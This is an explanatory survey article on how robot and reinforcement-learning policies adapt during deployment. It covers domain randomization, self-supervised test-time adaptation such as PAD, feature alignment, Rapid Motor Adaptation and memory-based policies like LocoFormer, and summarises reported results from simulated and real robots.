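# Online adaptation of robot and reinforcement-learning policies during deployment

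## What changes when a robot policy adapts during deployment?

Online adaptation means adjusting a robot's behaviour while it works, in response to conditions its training did not cover. The behaviour comes from a policy, a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. The network's numerical parameters, called weights, determine what it computes. Engineers normally train a policy, install it and leave its weights unchanged throughout deployment, the period in which the robot does its real task. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha et al., 2026) describes such frozen policies as the rule for human-shaped robots, even though the robots' surroundings, tasks and bodies keep changing over years of service.

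A dog-sized, four-legged robot, for example, has learned to walk in a simulator, on ground with ordinary grip and with nothing on its back. In deployment, it carries a 5 kg box across a yard and steps onto ice. Its feet slip, and the box makes every stumble harder to correct. A frozen policy still uses the same mapping from observation to action, while an adaptive policy has perhaps a second to change its behavior.

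### How the robot learned to walk

The robot reads its sensors many times a second. Each reading, called an observation, contains the joint angles and speeds, the tilt of the body, and sometimes a camera image. The policy turns each observation into an action, commonly a target position for each joint. In *RMA*, the paper that introduced Rapid Motor Adaptation, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) ran such a policy on a 12 kg quadruped, where it set targets for 12 joints a hundred times a second.

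Engineers rarely write this mapping by hand. They use reinforcement learning, which *Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) describes as trial and error. An agent observes its state, acts, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Over many such steps, it learns which behaviour earns more reward. Choosing the reward takes care. Kumar and colleagues rewarded forward speed up to 0.35 metres per second and subtracted penalties for wasted work, hard footfalls, jerky torques, slipping feet and several other faults. With the penalties at full strength from the start, the simulated robot learned to stay where it was, because standing still avoided nearly all of them. The researchers had to start with small penalties and raise them gradually.

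Training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards over a whole run, with later rewards counting slightly less:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number slightly below 1, and E is the average over many runs. Many current methods split the learner into an actor and a critic, as the review *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network that estimates the expected return from a given action in a given situation. These estimates guide the actor's improvement. After training, engineers often discard the critic and install only the actor.

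A deployed robot has an actor but usually no reward. Several of the quantities used to compute a walking reward are available only in simulation. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the body's forward speed and the forces under the feet among the things its real robot could not observe. Much of the research on adaptation is a search for another signal to use in place of the reward.

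### Why one policy for everything walks cautiously

Robots learn to walk in simulation because learning takes many steps and falls. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) collected 147 million simulated time steps, about 34 days of continuous walking, just to train the part of their system that recognises a change in the robot's body.

A simulator never matches the real world exactly, and the difference in physics or images is called the sim-to-real gap. Kumar and colleagues attribute it to three causes: the robot differs from its model, real terrain varies more than simulated terrain, and simulators model contact forces and soft ground poorly. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, adds delay as another cause. Many simulators pause the physics until the policy returns an action, whereas a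 real robot keeps moving while its computer calculates the next action, so each command arrives slightly late.

The usual remedy is domain randomization, which means training under many randomly varied simulated conditions so that one policy copes with all of them. Kumar and colleagues varied the friction coefficient from 0.05 to 4.5 and the load from 0 to 6 kg. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), a narrower range also helped on a real floor. A policy trained with friction between 0.6 and 1.0 walked more steadily on a wet vinyl sheet, used as a stand-in for ice, than one trained at exactly 1.0. Both policies slipped when walking backward, and they were hard to tell apart on carpet.

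Training on widely varied conditions can make a policy too cautious in the easy ones. Suppose a long stride earns a reward of 10 on dry ground and 0 on ice, where the robot falls, while a short shuffle earns 6 on both. If half the training runs are icy, the long stride averages 5 and the shuffle 6, so a policy that cannot tell the two surfaces apart learns to shuffle everywhere. A policy that could tell them apart would stride on dry ground, shuffle on ice and average 8. The aim of adaptation is to gain those two extra points.

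Lee also argues, in general terms, that training across widely different physics favours actions that are safe across the whole range, so the policy acts conservatively even on a robot in perfect working order. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) measured this effect. The error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.20 metres per second with carefully tuned randomization ranges and 0.27 with wide ones, but narrow ranges did more harm, raising it to 0.35.

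Dai and colleagues tested both approaches in simulation on a two-legged robot that weighed about 19 kg and carried a 15 kg load. A policy trained with loads of up to 3 kg completed only 3% of its walking segments. A policy trained with loads of up to 20 kg stayed upright by crouching deeply and walking on its knees. The researchers counted this gait as a failure every time, so the policy scored 0% even though the robot did not fall. A robot that walks on its knees whenever its load might be heavy is not very useful for carrying things.

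Lee advises measuring what can be measured beforehand and randomizing only over the remaining uncertainty. This is sound advice for a robot arm bolted to a bench, but it is less useful for a robot that will cross both dry concrete and ice, with and without a load on its back, in the same week.

### An agent that makes its own data

The idea of updating a network on the data it receives during use came to robotics from computer vision, where it is called test-time training or test-time adaptation. For example, an image classifier trained on clear photographs can adjust its weights on foggy ones without labels. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation During Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) brought this approach to control. Unlike a classifier's predictions, a robot's actions affect the next input it receives.

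Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* that data is less varied during deployment than during training. Training in simulation runs many robots in parallel in varied situations, whereas a deployed policy gets data from one robot in one place, and each observation closely resembles the one before it. They tested a standard adaptation method for classifiers, which adjusts the network towards more confident predictions, and found that it failed to restore a simulated quadruped's performance on rocky ground.

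Updating a policy also changes the data used to judge the update. If the robot on the ice updates its policy, begins to take shorter steps and stops slipping, the update may have worked, or the ice may have ended two metres back. A long step would show which, but the robot no longer takes long steps, so it stops producing the evidence that could show the update was unnecessary. If a bad update makes the robot fall, the next few seconds of data describe a robot lying on its side.

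Dai and colleagues measured how much the source of the data matters. They trained a network to predict how the robot moves and improved a walking policy inside that learned model. With data from a single well-trained policy, the model predicted steady walking for a candidate policy that collapsed at once in the real simulator. They then fixed the amount of data at 40,000 steps and varied only the number of policies that generated it. The improved walker's normalised return was 0.15 with data from one policy, 0.42 with 50 and 0.90 with 320. A robot that learns only from its own current behaviour corresponds to the single-policy case.

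### What can change, on what signal, and how fast

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods for adapting during deployment by the signal that drives the change, what changes, how long changes build up, and the purpose. The first three are enough to classify the robot methods.

The least invasive way to adapt a policy is to leave all its weights fixed and give it an extra input called the latent context, a short vector describing current conditions. A separate network infers this vector from the robot's recent movement. Kumar and colleagues used the last half second of movement and updated the vector ten times a second. Li and colleagues similarly gave their policy an estimate of the robot's own physical state. In simulation, the estimate adjusted to a sudden extra load within 0.4 seconds, and a real quadruped walked carrying 5 kg,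 where policies without adaptation failed. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) instead computes the vector from prediction error, using gradient steps to adjust it until a frozen model correctly predicts the outcomes of recent actions.

A second option is to update the model of the robot, which predicts what an action will do. Each wrong prediction provides a training example that needs no manual labeling, because the robot observes the actual result a moment later.

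Other methods update the policy's own weights. Hansen and colleagues update the layers that interpret the camera image and keep the layers that choose the action fixed. They use a self-supervised objective, meaning that the training target comes from the observations and actions themselves. The network learns to predict the action taken between two successive images. Alfarra and colleagues update the whole actor and keep the critic, which others discard, using its value estimate in place of reward. They attached weights to two of a real quadruped's lower legs, and after 4 minutes of adaptation its average score for following speed commands rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of a possible 150. The original policy had trained on flat ground without randomization, so it had plenty of room for improvement.

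When a reward is available on the robot, the policy can change much more, and adaptation can take much longer. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a 60 kg quadruped learned to walk in almost an hour of practice on the real robot. On a slippery surface, it lost its footing at first but eventually learned to slide forward with its body level. Nguyen and colleagues report that a real quadruped trained with DayDreamer learned to walk in about an hour and then adapted to being pushed within ten minutes. They also describe HIL-SERL, in which a person steps in to correct a robot arm as it practises. A person can also give much less feedback. The method in *Asking Less, Adapting Better* (2026), for agents that follow spoken or written directions through a building, asks a person whether one particular step was right and corrects the policy only at that step.

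| What changes | Signal | Timescale | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent context, with all weights frozen | Recent states and actions, or prediction error | Fractions of a second | Kumar and colleagues: half a second of history |
| Model of the robot, then the policy that trains inside it | Prediction error, then reward computed in the model | Between tasks, from about 30 minutes of data | Dai and colleagues |
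| Part of the policy's weights | Self-supervised objective | Every control step | Hansen and colleagues |
| All the actor's weights | Value estimate from a frozen critic | Every 128 control steps, over 4 minutes on the real robot | Alfarra and colleagues |
| Predictive model and policy | Reward | Ten minutes to an hour | DayDreamer, in Nguyen and colleagues |
| Policy's weights | Reward and human correction | 1 to 2.5 hours | HIL-SERL, in Nguyen and colleagues |

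Researchers disagree about how much of this adaptation counts as learning. Niu and colleagues use the term only when feedback modifies something the system stores and reuses, and they exclude internal values that change as a network runs normally. By that rule, a network that only recomputes its latent context from the last half second of data is not learning, even though the robot walks differently on ice as a result.

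### Within a task and between tasks

Some changes take effect while the robot is still doing the task that prompted them, and others only after it has stopped, a distinction the timescale column obscures. Nguyen and colleagues base their account of humanoids on this distinction. In a fast loop of milliseconds to seconds, the robot acts with a fixed policy. In a slow loop of hours to months, it accumulates experience and its policy is updated. In practice, weights can also change inside the fast loop, as they do at every step in Hansen and colleagues' method.

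The robot on the ice can avoid its first fall only by adapting during the task, but then nobody checks the change before the robot acts on it.

An update between tasks can be far more thorough. Dai and colleagues ran 20 different policies on their real robot to gather about 30 minutes of movement under the new conditions, corrected the learned model with that data, and retrained the walking policy entirely inside the model. They then tested the new policy on the robot in five trials with the 15 kg load and five on an oiled plastic sheet. The original policy had failed every trial, while the retrained one succeeded in four of the five with the load and all five on oil. The samples are tiny, but the difference is large. Collecting half an hour of data may be risky, since Kumar and colleagues had argued that even three to five minutes of walking on difficult ground could wreck a robot whose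 policy does not yet suit it. Dai and colleagues chose policies that stayed controllable, and they list safer data collection as future work.

A pause between tasks also gives engineers time to inspect an update, which they can't do when a robot adapts mid-stride. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, treat newly trained weights as a candidate that needs validation before release, and treat release as separate from switching the policy on in any particular robot. An engineer can put the candidate through the same trials as its predecessor and keep the old policy if it did better.

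The best argument for leaving the weights alone is that engineers can test a frozen policy once and then deploy the same network. A policy that takes in a latent context keeps most of this advantage because its weights stay fixed. Its behaviour depends on what has just happened, though, so the tests have to include changes such as stepping from dry ground onto ice and back again. Once the weights change, earlier test results apply only to the earlier network. Engineers can then test only the updating procedure, by running it through many sequences of conditions. Alfarra and colleagues did some of this testing in simulation. They made the conditions steadily worse, returned the robot to flat ground, and found that it walked as well there as the original policy. That is encouraging for the sequences they tried. Tests of a frozen policy are limited too, since they cover only the conditions that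 someone thought to include, and the robot in the yard may well have passed all of its tests on dry ground.

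## Can a policy adjust to new visual conditions without a reward?

A policy that takes only images as input can fail when its surroundings look different, even if the task stays the same. For example, a robot arm might learn in a simulator to push a yellow cube onto a red disc, on a plain table under even light. If somebody spreads a patterned cloth on the table or switches on coloured lights during deployment, the images will differ from everything in training. This difference between training and deployment conditions is called distribution shift.

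Policy Adaptation during Deployment (PAD), a self-supervised method by Hansen and colleagues, is designed to adjust a policy to new visual conditions without a reward. It became a standard baseline for later work.

### One encoder, two heads

PAD splits the policy network into an encoder, which turns each camera image into a compact set of numbers called features, and an action head, which turns the features into an action. A self-supervised head uses the same features to make a prediction that the robot can check for itself.

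For robot control, the self-supervised head performs inverse dynamics prediction. It receives the features of two successive images and predicts the action that the robot took between them. The robot has a record of its own command, so it can compute the error without a human label:

L = ‖aₜ − h(e(sₜ), e(sₜ₊₁))‖²

Here sₜ is the image at time t, aₜ is the action, e is the encoder and h is the self-supervised head. During training, when a reward is available, engineers minimise a joint loss:

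J + αL

J is the reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the policy earns more reward, and α sets the weight of the prediction task. Both terms train the encoder, so it has to learn features that both heads can use.

In deployment J drops out, because nothing supplies the reward, and only L remains. The robot then repeats a short cycle:

1. It takes a new image and computes L from the latest pair of images and the action between them.
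2. It makes one gradient step, a small change to the weights in the direction that lowers L, on the encoder and the self-supervised head.
3. It passes the new image through the updated encoder and the unchanged action head, and executes the resulting action.

Under unfamiliar lighting, the encoder's features shift and the action predictions get worse. Correcting those predictions is meant to also bring the features back to a form that the action head can use. The action head stays fixed because L measures only whether the network can recognise an action, and bad actions are just as useful as good ones for that purpose.

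Hansen and colleagues rejected predicting the next features from the current features and the action because this task has a trivial solution. If the encoder maps every image to the same vector, such as all zeros, the prediction is always perfect, but the action head receives the same input wherever the cube is. Inverse dynamics doesn't have this solution, because constant features carry no information about the action and the error stays high.

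### What PAD achieved in 2020

PAD improved performance in 31 of 36 test environments. For the real arm, Hansen and colleagues trained the policy entirely in simulation and ran it 25 times in each setting. They compared it with a policy that had the same joint training but frozen weights, which isolates the effect of adapting. Adapting raised the success rate for pushes from 64% to 88% on the patterned cloth (16 to 22 runs) and from 72% to 84% under moving disco lights (18 to 21 runs). With so few runs, the size of the effect is uncertain. The cloth also greatly increased friction, so that result does not measure visual adaptation alone.

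Nothing in L explicitly stops the features from drifting away from what the action head needs. Hansen and colleagues checked for drift by running simulated tasks for ten times the usual length. PAD still scored higher than the frozen policy in six of seven tasks (5,505 versus 3,830 on a walker task, for example) and slightly lower in the seventh. Even these runs are very short compared with a robot's working life.

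One variant of PAD discards each update, so every step starts again from the original weights. On the walking task with random colours, the frozen policy scored 406, this variant 441 and ordinary PAD 468. Ordinary PAD beat the variant in seven of nine tasks. Much of the benefit therefore comes from accumulating updates, but harmful updates can accumulate too.

Fine-tuning the walking policy with rewards collected in the new conditions gave a score of 395 after one episode of data, 489 after ten and 561 after a hundred. PAD scored 468, close to the ten-episode result, without any rewards or previously collected data from those conditions.

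### A proxy that works against the task

The most informative result is a failure in a simulated maze, where Hansen and colleagues also tested PAD. The agent earns points at green columns and loses them at lanterns and as time passes. An agent acting at random scored about −870. They compared inverse dynamics with rotation prediction, in which the self-supervised head predicts whether the image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

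| Maze | Inverse dynamics, frozen | Inverse dynamics, adapting | Rotation, frozen | Rotation, adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 585 | −416 | 729 | 681 |
| New wall textures | −302 | −428 | −206 | −74 |
| New floor textures | −47 | −530 | −294 | −209 |
| New ceiling textures | 166 | −508 | 128 | 281 |
| New lighting | 239 | −460 | −84 | 312 |

Adapting with inverse dynamics lowered the agent's score in every row, although scores varied widely between training runs. The first row matters most because it used the training maze, so unfamiliar textures cannot explain the drop of about 1,000 points there.

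A little calculus shows how this can happen. If a gradient step of size η lowers L, its effect on the task loss J is approximately

ΔJ ≈ −η ∇J · ∇L

where ∇J and ∇L are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the encoder's weights. When the gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and the step improves both. When they point in opposing directions, every step that improves the prediction makes the agent worse at its task. During joint training, the J term can correct such damage. In deployment it is gone.

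In the maze, turning left shifts the whole image to the right, whatever the image contains. The encoder can therefore help predict the turn well by tracking any strong edge, and distinguishing a column from a lantern doesn't improve the prediction. Updates that improve the features for predicting motion may weaken this distinction, even though the score depends on it. This is one plausible mechanism, but Hansen and colleagues conjecture only that the proxy's features and gradients must correlate sufficiently with the task. They add that inverse dynamics may be too easy to be useful when there are few possible actions.

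Adapting with rotation prediction helped on only four of nine simulated control tasks, so it isn't a general remedy. Engineers have to choose a proxy that suits the task, and the deployed robot cannot check their choice because computing ∇J requires the missing reward. The proxy loss L can fall steadily while performance collapses. Hansen and colleagues discovered this problem only because the simulator measured performance.

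### Training on altered images instead

Another approach is to train the encoder before deployment so that it needs no adaptation. Hansen and Wang (2020) did this in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, using data augmentation, or training on artificially altered images. They blended each training image in equal parts with a random photograph and trained the encoder to recover the features of the original. The policy learned only from unblended images, because heavy alteration tends to destabilise reinforcement learning.

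The resulting frozen policy beat earlier methods, including PAD, in nine of ten test settings. On a task of catching a ball in a cup with random colours, it scored 949 to PAD's 563. The random photographs used in training look nothing like random recolouring, so the benefit did not come simply from training on the test conditions. The type of alteration still mattered. Training with random image filters, which mostly change colours and textures, worked noticeably less well against video backgrounds.

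This seriously weakened the case for reward-free adaptation. Augmentation adds no computation during deployment and leaves the policy frozen, so tests done before deployment still apply to it.

### Bringing features back to the training distribution

Later adaptation methods gave the encoder a more direct target than PAD did. *Invariance Through Latent Alignment* (Yoneda, Yang and colleagues, 2021) stores features from the training environment for use during deployment. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the stored features from new ones, while the encoder learns to make the new features indistinguishable from the stored ones. The action head stays frozen and receives inputs that resemble those it had in training.

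Averaged over nine simulated tasks with strong background distractions, the unadapted policy scored 213, PAD 279 and alignment 425. The unadapted policy scored 835 without distractions, so alignment recovered about a third of the loss and PAD about a tenth.

Yoneda and colleagues also adapted the encoder using only a dynamics objective, which combined forward and inverse prediction. The average score fell from 228 to 176 with new backgrounds and from 234 to 117 with new colours. They attribute this to the prediction networks having learned on training features, so the networks' errors give misleading gradients when the new features are far from those. If that is right, adapting through prediction works poorly under large visual shifts, when a robot most needs to adapt.

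Their results also show how adaptation and augmentation combine. Averaged over the nine background tests, a policy trained with a standard algorithm scores 214, and the same policy with alignment scores 311. A frozen policy trained with an augmentation method called SVEA scores 450, and adding alignment raises that to 732. Augmentation alone therefore helped more than adaptation alone, and adaptation gave a larger gain when the policy had been trained with augmentation.

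Results were similar on a real robot arm. A policy trained in simulation with SVEA reached a marked target in 15% of 20 runs, mostly because it kept moving the gripper to the same edge of the table. After alignment, it reached the target in about 90% of runs.

Alignment assumes that the robot encounters similar situations in training and deployment. Otherwise the encoder may learn to give different situations similar representations. Yoneda and colleagues met this condition by moving the robot at random during training, and again in deployment before it attempted the task. Random motion is tolerable for an arm above an empty table, but a walking robot would fall over. Yoneda and colleagues also found that performance did not rise steadily with more updates, so it is unclear when to stop updating.

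### How much a missing reward costs

*Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Ying et al., 2025) keeps the policy fixed and adapts a separate network that cleans up the policy's input images. One loss trains this network to produce image sequences that a frozen world model can reproduce. The world model is a network that has learned how scenes change in response to actions. A second loss requires that the original, cluttered image be recoverable from the cleaned one, which prevents the network from producing clean images that don't match the scene.

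The standard version of the method also uses rewards, but Zhou and colleagues measured its performance without them. The table gives averages over five simulated tasks in which a video replaces the whole background. SGQN and SVEA are both augmentation methods.

| Method | Adapts in deployment | Uses reward in deployment | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image cleaning with rewards | Yes | Yes | 841 |
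| SGQN | No | No | 748 |
| SVEA | No | No | 468 |
| Image cleaning without rewards | Yes | No | 317 |
| PAD | Yes | No | 159 |

Without a reward, the cleaning method doubles PAD's score but still scores far below both frozen policies trained with augmentation. It outperforms them only when it has rewards.

Zhou and colleagues prove a result that helps explain the gap. Suppose two clean images, A and B, occur equally often in training, and two distorted images, X and Y, occur equally often in deployment. Matching the frequencies cannot establish whether X is a distorted A or a distorted B, since both pairings fit the data. If A always earns a reward and B never does, the reward shows which pairing is correct. Rewards also steer the cleaning network towards critical details that occupy very few pixels, such as the ball in the cup-catching task.

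Augmentation also has a weakness. When Zhou and colleagues masked a quarter of each image, SGQN's average fell to 276, and adding the cleaning network raised it to 519. The network had been adapted on data from a different policy, so it could help a policy other than the one it was adapted with. However, its standard training used rewards, so the result does not show how well reward-free adaptation could work here.

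### Adapting a world model during planning

In 2026, much of the new work shifted from policies to planners. A planner uses a world model to predict the results of many action sequences and picks the one that should end closest to an image of the goal. Under model predictive control (MPC), the robot executes only the first part of the plan and then plans again. Each executed action shows whether the model's prediction was right, so every cycle also produces a training example for the model.

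*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) updates such a model with one gradient step per planning cycle. Its objective is forward prediction in feature space, which Hansen and colleagues had avoided. To guard against collapse to the trivial solution, it uses a stop-gradient, which treats the features of the next image as a fixed target so that the update cannot reduce the error by moving the target. It changes only the last layers of the encoder and predictor, and restores the original weights before each episode. Removing the stop-gradient made little difference, which suggests that such small updates already limit collapse.

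In simulated block-pushing, adaptation nearly doubled the success rate on unfamiliar shapes and gave clear gains under blur, noise and darkness. The gains were modest when the block or its target marker turned red, probably because the model had used colour to tell the two apart. Wang and colleagues suggest that augmentation might help.

*Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) describes another mismatch between proxy and task. An adapting model learns only from the actions the robot takes, so it can predict the results of those actions perfectly and still be wrong about the actions that would reach the goal. The paper adds a second term to the loss, the predicted distance to the goal over the planner's candidate plans, which makes the model more optimistic. The robot then tries a plan and either reaches the goal, if the optimism was justified, or fails,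 and the failure corrects the model.

Across eight shifted settings in which only the predictor changed, prediction-only adaptation raised success by an average of 6.9 percentage points over the frozen model, and the optimistic version raised it by 13.5. With recoloured objects, the gains were 2.7 and 17.1 points. The optimistic version solved more tasks even though it did not consistently predict the robot's own movements better, so prediction error alone was a poor measure of success.

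The goal image partly replaces a reward here, but adaptation can still lower performance. In a simple navigation task called TwoRoom, the frozen model succeeded 61.0% of the time under visual corruption. Prediction-only adaptation lowered this to 57.6% and optimistic adaptation to 57.2%. On clean images, both methods also did slightly worse than the frozen model. Mete and colleagues do not establish the cause.

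Other methods from 2026 limit which parts of the model are updated. *Sandwich-Residuals* (2026) keeps the pretrained encoder and predictor frozen and trains only small added modules. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) freezes the encoder and a learned reward estimate and updates only the predictor, which suits changed physics better than changed images. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) criticises this family of methods for lacking calibration, a reliable measure of how far to trust an inferred change. It instead keeps the whole model frozen and estimates how the effect of the robot's commands has shifted, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. A similar method for visual changes would help with the problem PAD exposed, that a robot without a reward cannot tell a good update from a bad one.

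### Augmentation or adaptation?

For a small visual policy that engineers can still train, strong augmentation is the better first choice. It outperformed reward-free adaptation in the direct comparisons on recoloured scenes and video backgrounds, often by a wide margin. Adaptation is more promising as an addition to augmentation, particularly for changes that augmentation handles badly, such as a moved camera. It may also be the only option when retraining a model is too expensive. This is common with vision-language-action policies, which are large pretrained networks that turn images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. However, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in *TTT-VLA* that PAD's conclusions do not transfer directly to these policies.

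The planning results of 2026 do not yet overturn this ranking, because their main comparisons are in simulation and with frozen or differently adapted versions of the same models. A fairer test would first train the model with heavy augmentation and then measure what adaptation adds, as Yoneda and colleagues did for policies in 2021.

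## How does a legged robot adapt in under a second with frozen weights?

A walking robot that steps onto ice has to respond before it falls, which leaves little time for gradient steps. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) avoids them by changing only the latent context vector that its policy receives. RMA estimates this vector from proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own joints, forces and motion, so it needs no camera.

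### Phase one: a policy that receives the true conditions

A simulator contains exact values for things that a real robot cannot measure directly. Kumar and colleagues used 17 of them: three for the mass and position of the load, twelve for the strength of the motors, one for friction and one for the height of the ground under the feet. Researchers call such values privileged information because they are available during training but not during deployment.

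An encoder network, μ, compresses these 17 numbers, e, into a latent context of 8 numbers, z. Work on legged robots calls this vector the extrinsics. The policy, π, receives z along with the robot's state, x, and its previous action:

z = μ(e)

aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, z)

Reinforcement learning trains the two networks together, so the reward determines which information the encoder keeps when it compresses its input. If a heavy load and weak motors both require more torque, for example, the encoder can give them similar vectors, because the policy can respond to both in the same way. This phase took 1.2 billion simulated steps, or about 24 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics processor.

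### Phase two: estimating the vector from movement

The real robot has no access to e, but its own movement contains clues. A leg that pushes backward on ice moves differently from one that receives the same command on concrete. RMA's adaptation module, φ, takes the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second, and estimates z from them. The simulator supplies the correct answer, so this is ordinary supervised learning. Training minimises the squared error:

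‖φ(last 50 states and actions) − z‖²

The simplest way to collect training data, recording the robot's movements while the policy uses the true z, would capture only good walking. In deployment, the module's first bad estimate could make the robot stumble. The stumble would produce movements unlike any in the training data, which could make the next estimate worse.

Kumar and colleagues therefore started with an untrained module and had the policy walk using the module's poor estimates. They paired each half second of the resulting movement with the true z, updated the module and repeated the process 1,000 times, which took three hours. The module learned to recognise ice from the movements of a robot already slipping.

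On the real robot, the policy runs 100 times a second but the module runs only 10 times, because processing 50 time steps is slow on a small onboard computer. Between updates, the policy uses the module's most recent estimate. This works because loads and surfaces change much less often than joint angles. The researchers also tried a single network that took the whole history as input and produced actions directly. It walked unnaturally, performed poorly in simulation and could run only 10 times a second on the robot.

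### How well RMA worked

The simulated tests used slightly wider ranges than training, such as loads of up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg. Conditions also changed at random during each run, about once every 100 steps on average. The success rates below come from three training runs of each method, with 1,000 test episodes for each.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy given the true vector | 76.2% |
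| RMA | 73.5% |
| Robust policy (domain randomization, no vector) | 62.4% |
| Explicit identification of the physical parameters | 56.5% |
| RMA without the adaptation module | 52.1% |
| Vector optimised on 40,000 steps of test data | 41.7% |

RMA scored less than three percentage points lower with an estimated vector than with the true one. Estimating the 17 physical values directly worked much worse, even though they contain more information than the vector. Different combinations of values can produce the same movement, so the history is often not enough to tell them apart. Without its adaptation module, RMA did worse than the robust policy, which was trained without a vector. The slowest method came last because the conditions kept changing while it collected data.

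Indoors, Kumar and colleagues ran five trials of each method on each real-world task, or only two if a method failed badly, to protect the robot. RMA crossed foam and a mattress every time and stepped down 15 cm in 80% of trials. It had a high success rate carrying loads of up to 12 kg, which is the robot's own weight and twice the maximum load in training. Without the module, the robot rarely fell under loads above 8 kg, but it didn't move forward. Outdoors, RMA never failed on sand or mud and succeeded in 70% of its attempts to walk down steps on a hiking trail.

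With five trials, a single fall changes the success rate by 20 points. A bigger weakness is that, on the real robot, the researchers compared RMA only with the manufacturer's controller and with RMA's own policy without the module. They left out the robust policy, which was trained with domain randomization, to limit damage to the hardware, so RMA's 11-point advantage over it was measured only in simulation.

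### Crossing an oily sheet

Kumar and colleagues recorded two of the eight numbers in the estimated vector while the robot walked across an oiled plastic sheet with its feet wrapped in plastic. About two seconds into the run, the feet began to slip, the regular gait broke down, and both numbers shifted. The policy's weights stayed the same, but the new vector led it to produce different joint targets for the same state. Knee torque settled slightly higher, and the steps returned to roughly their original timing.

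The two numbers stayed shifted after the gait had recovered, while the robot was still on the oil. This suggests that the vector represented the surface, since a signal that only registered the stumble would have faded. RMA succeeded in 90% of its runs across the oil. In another test, researchers threw a 5 kg bag onto the robot's back, and its body sagged and then rose again. Two other numbers in the vector jumped and stayed changed.

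The eight numbers have no physical units, so an engineer can tell from the vector that something has changed but cannot read the friction from it. This makes it hard to check an estimate while the robot is walking.

### Bipeds, arms and hands

Two-legged robots are less stable, so errors in the vector matter more. In *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022) applied RMA to Cassie, a life-sized biped. They compressed 147 simulated values into 8 numbers and gave the module about two seconds of history, but its error stayed too high. They then developed A-RMA, which adds a third phase in simulation. This phase freezes the module and trains the policy further on the module's imperfect estimates, so the policy learns to walk despite the errors it will meet in deployment.

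In a second simulator, RMA and A-RMA both stayed stable at a friction coefficient of 0.2, below the training minimum of 0.3, while a robust policy needed 0.3. A-RMA's third phase helped only slightly in that test, reducing the error in following a commanded forward speed from 0.091 to 0.085 and barely changing the sideways error. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) instead tunes the vector on a real humanoid.

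Researchers have also applied RMA to manipulation. *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design* (2026) uses the same two phases and 8-number vector for a robot hand, with a history of 30 steps. *CoRMA* (2026) adds force readings to the history for arms that insert and thread parts, and fine-tunes the policy on a frozen module's estimates.

Results were less favourable to RMA in a test with a real arm that pushes objects. *TAM* (2026) describes a module that corrects the motor torques after the policy has chosen an action. The correction helped both an ordinary policy and an RMA policy, but the ordinary policy performed better with it. The RMA policy had trained under stronger randomization and pushed more conservatively, even though its estimate of the current conditions should make such caution unnecessary. It turned the gripper through a total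 of 250 degrees, compared with 334 for the ordinary policy.

### Longer memories and many bodies

A robot can recognise a slip from half a second of movement, but it may need a longer history to work out how to walk with a missing lower leg. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, with a memory of up to about 18 seconds. It has no separate adaptation module and receives no description of the robot's body.

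Training also differed from RMA's. Each simulated robot made several attempts in a row and kept its memory after a fall. The objective was the total reward over all attempts, so a fall in the first could be worthwhile if it led to better walking later.

Liu and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set. They scored each run from 0 to 1 by progress towards a goal.

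| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained directly on the test robot | 0.99 |
| LocoFormer after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| LocoFormer with no practice | 0.96 |
| Transformer with a short memory, given a description of the body | 0.78 |
| GRU, an older type of network with memory | 0.37 |

The GRU trained in the same way but scored low, which shows that memory is not enough without the right type of network. Practice helped most on TRON1, a biped without ankles, whose score rose from 0.87 to 0.96.

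On real robots, the same policy adapted to a locked knee in two to three seconds. After the researchers cut off a quadruped's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then began to walk with large swings of the thighs. A quadruped made to stand on two legs fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third. Liu and colleagues present these cases as demonstrations and do not give success rates. The adaptation is also much slower than RMA's, and a seven-second delay is too long for a robot on ice.

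Drones have even less time to adapt. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a policy with only 2,084 parameters that can fly many different four-rotor drones. They first trained 1,000 teacher policies, each for one simulated drone, and then trained a single student to imitate all of them. The student's input doesn't identify the drone, so to imitate the right teacher, the student must infer the drone's properties from how it responds. It does this using a small recurrent memory of 16 numbers, which it updates at every step.

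Eschmann and colleagues tested whether the memory contained such information. They fitted a linear formula that predicts a drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the memory's contents, and it explained 95% of the variation on held-out data. Nobody had trained the network to estimate this ratio. It learned system identification, which means estimating a machine's physical properties from its behaviour, as a by-product of learning to fly.

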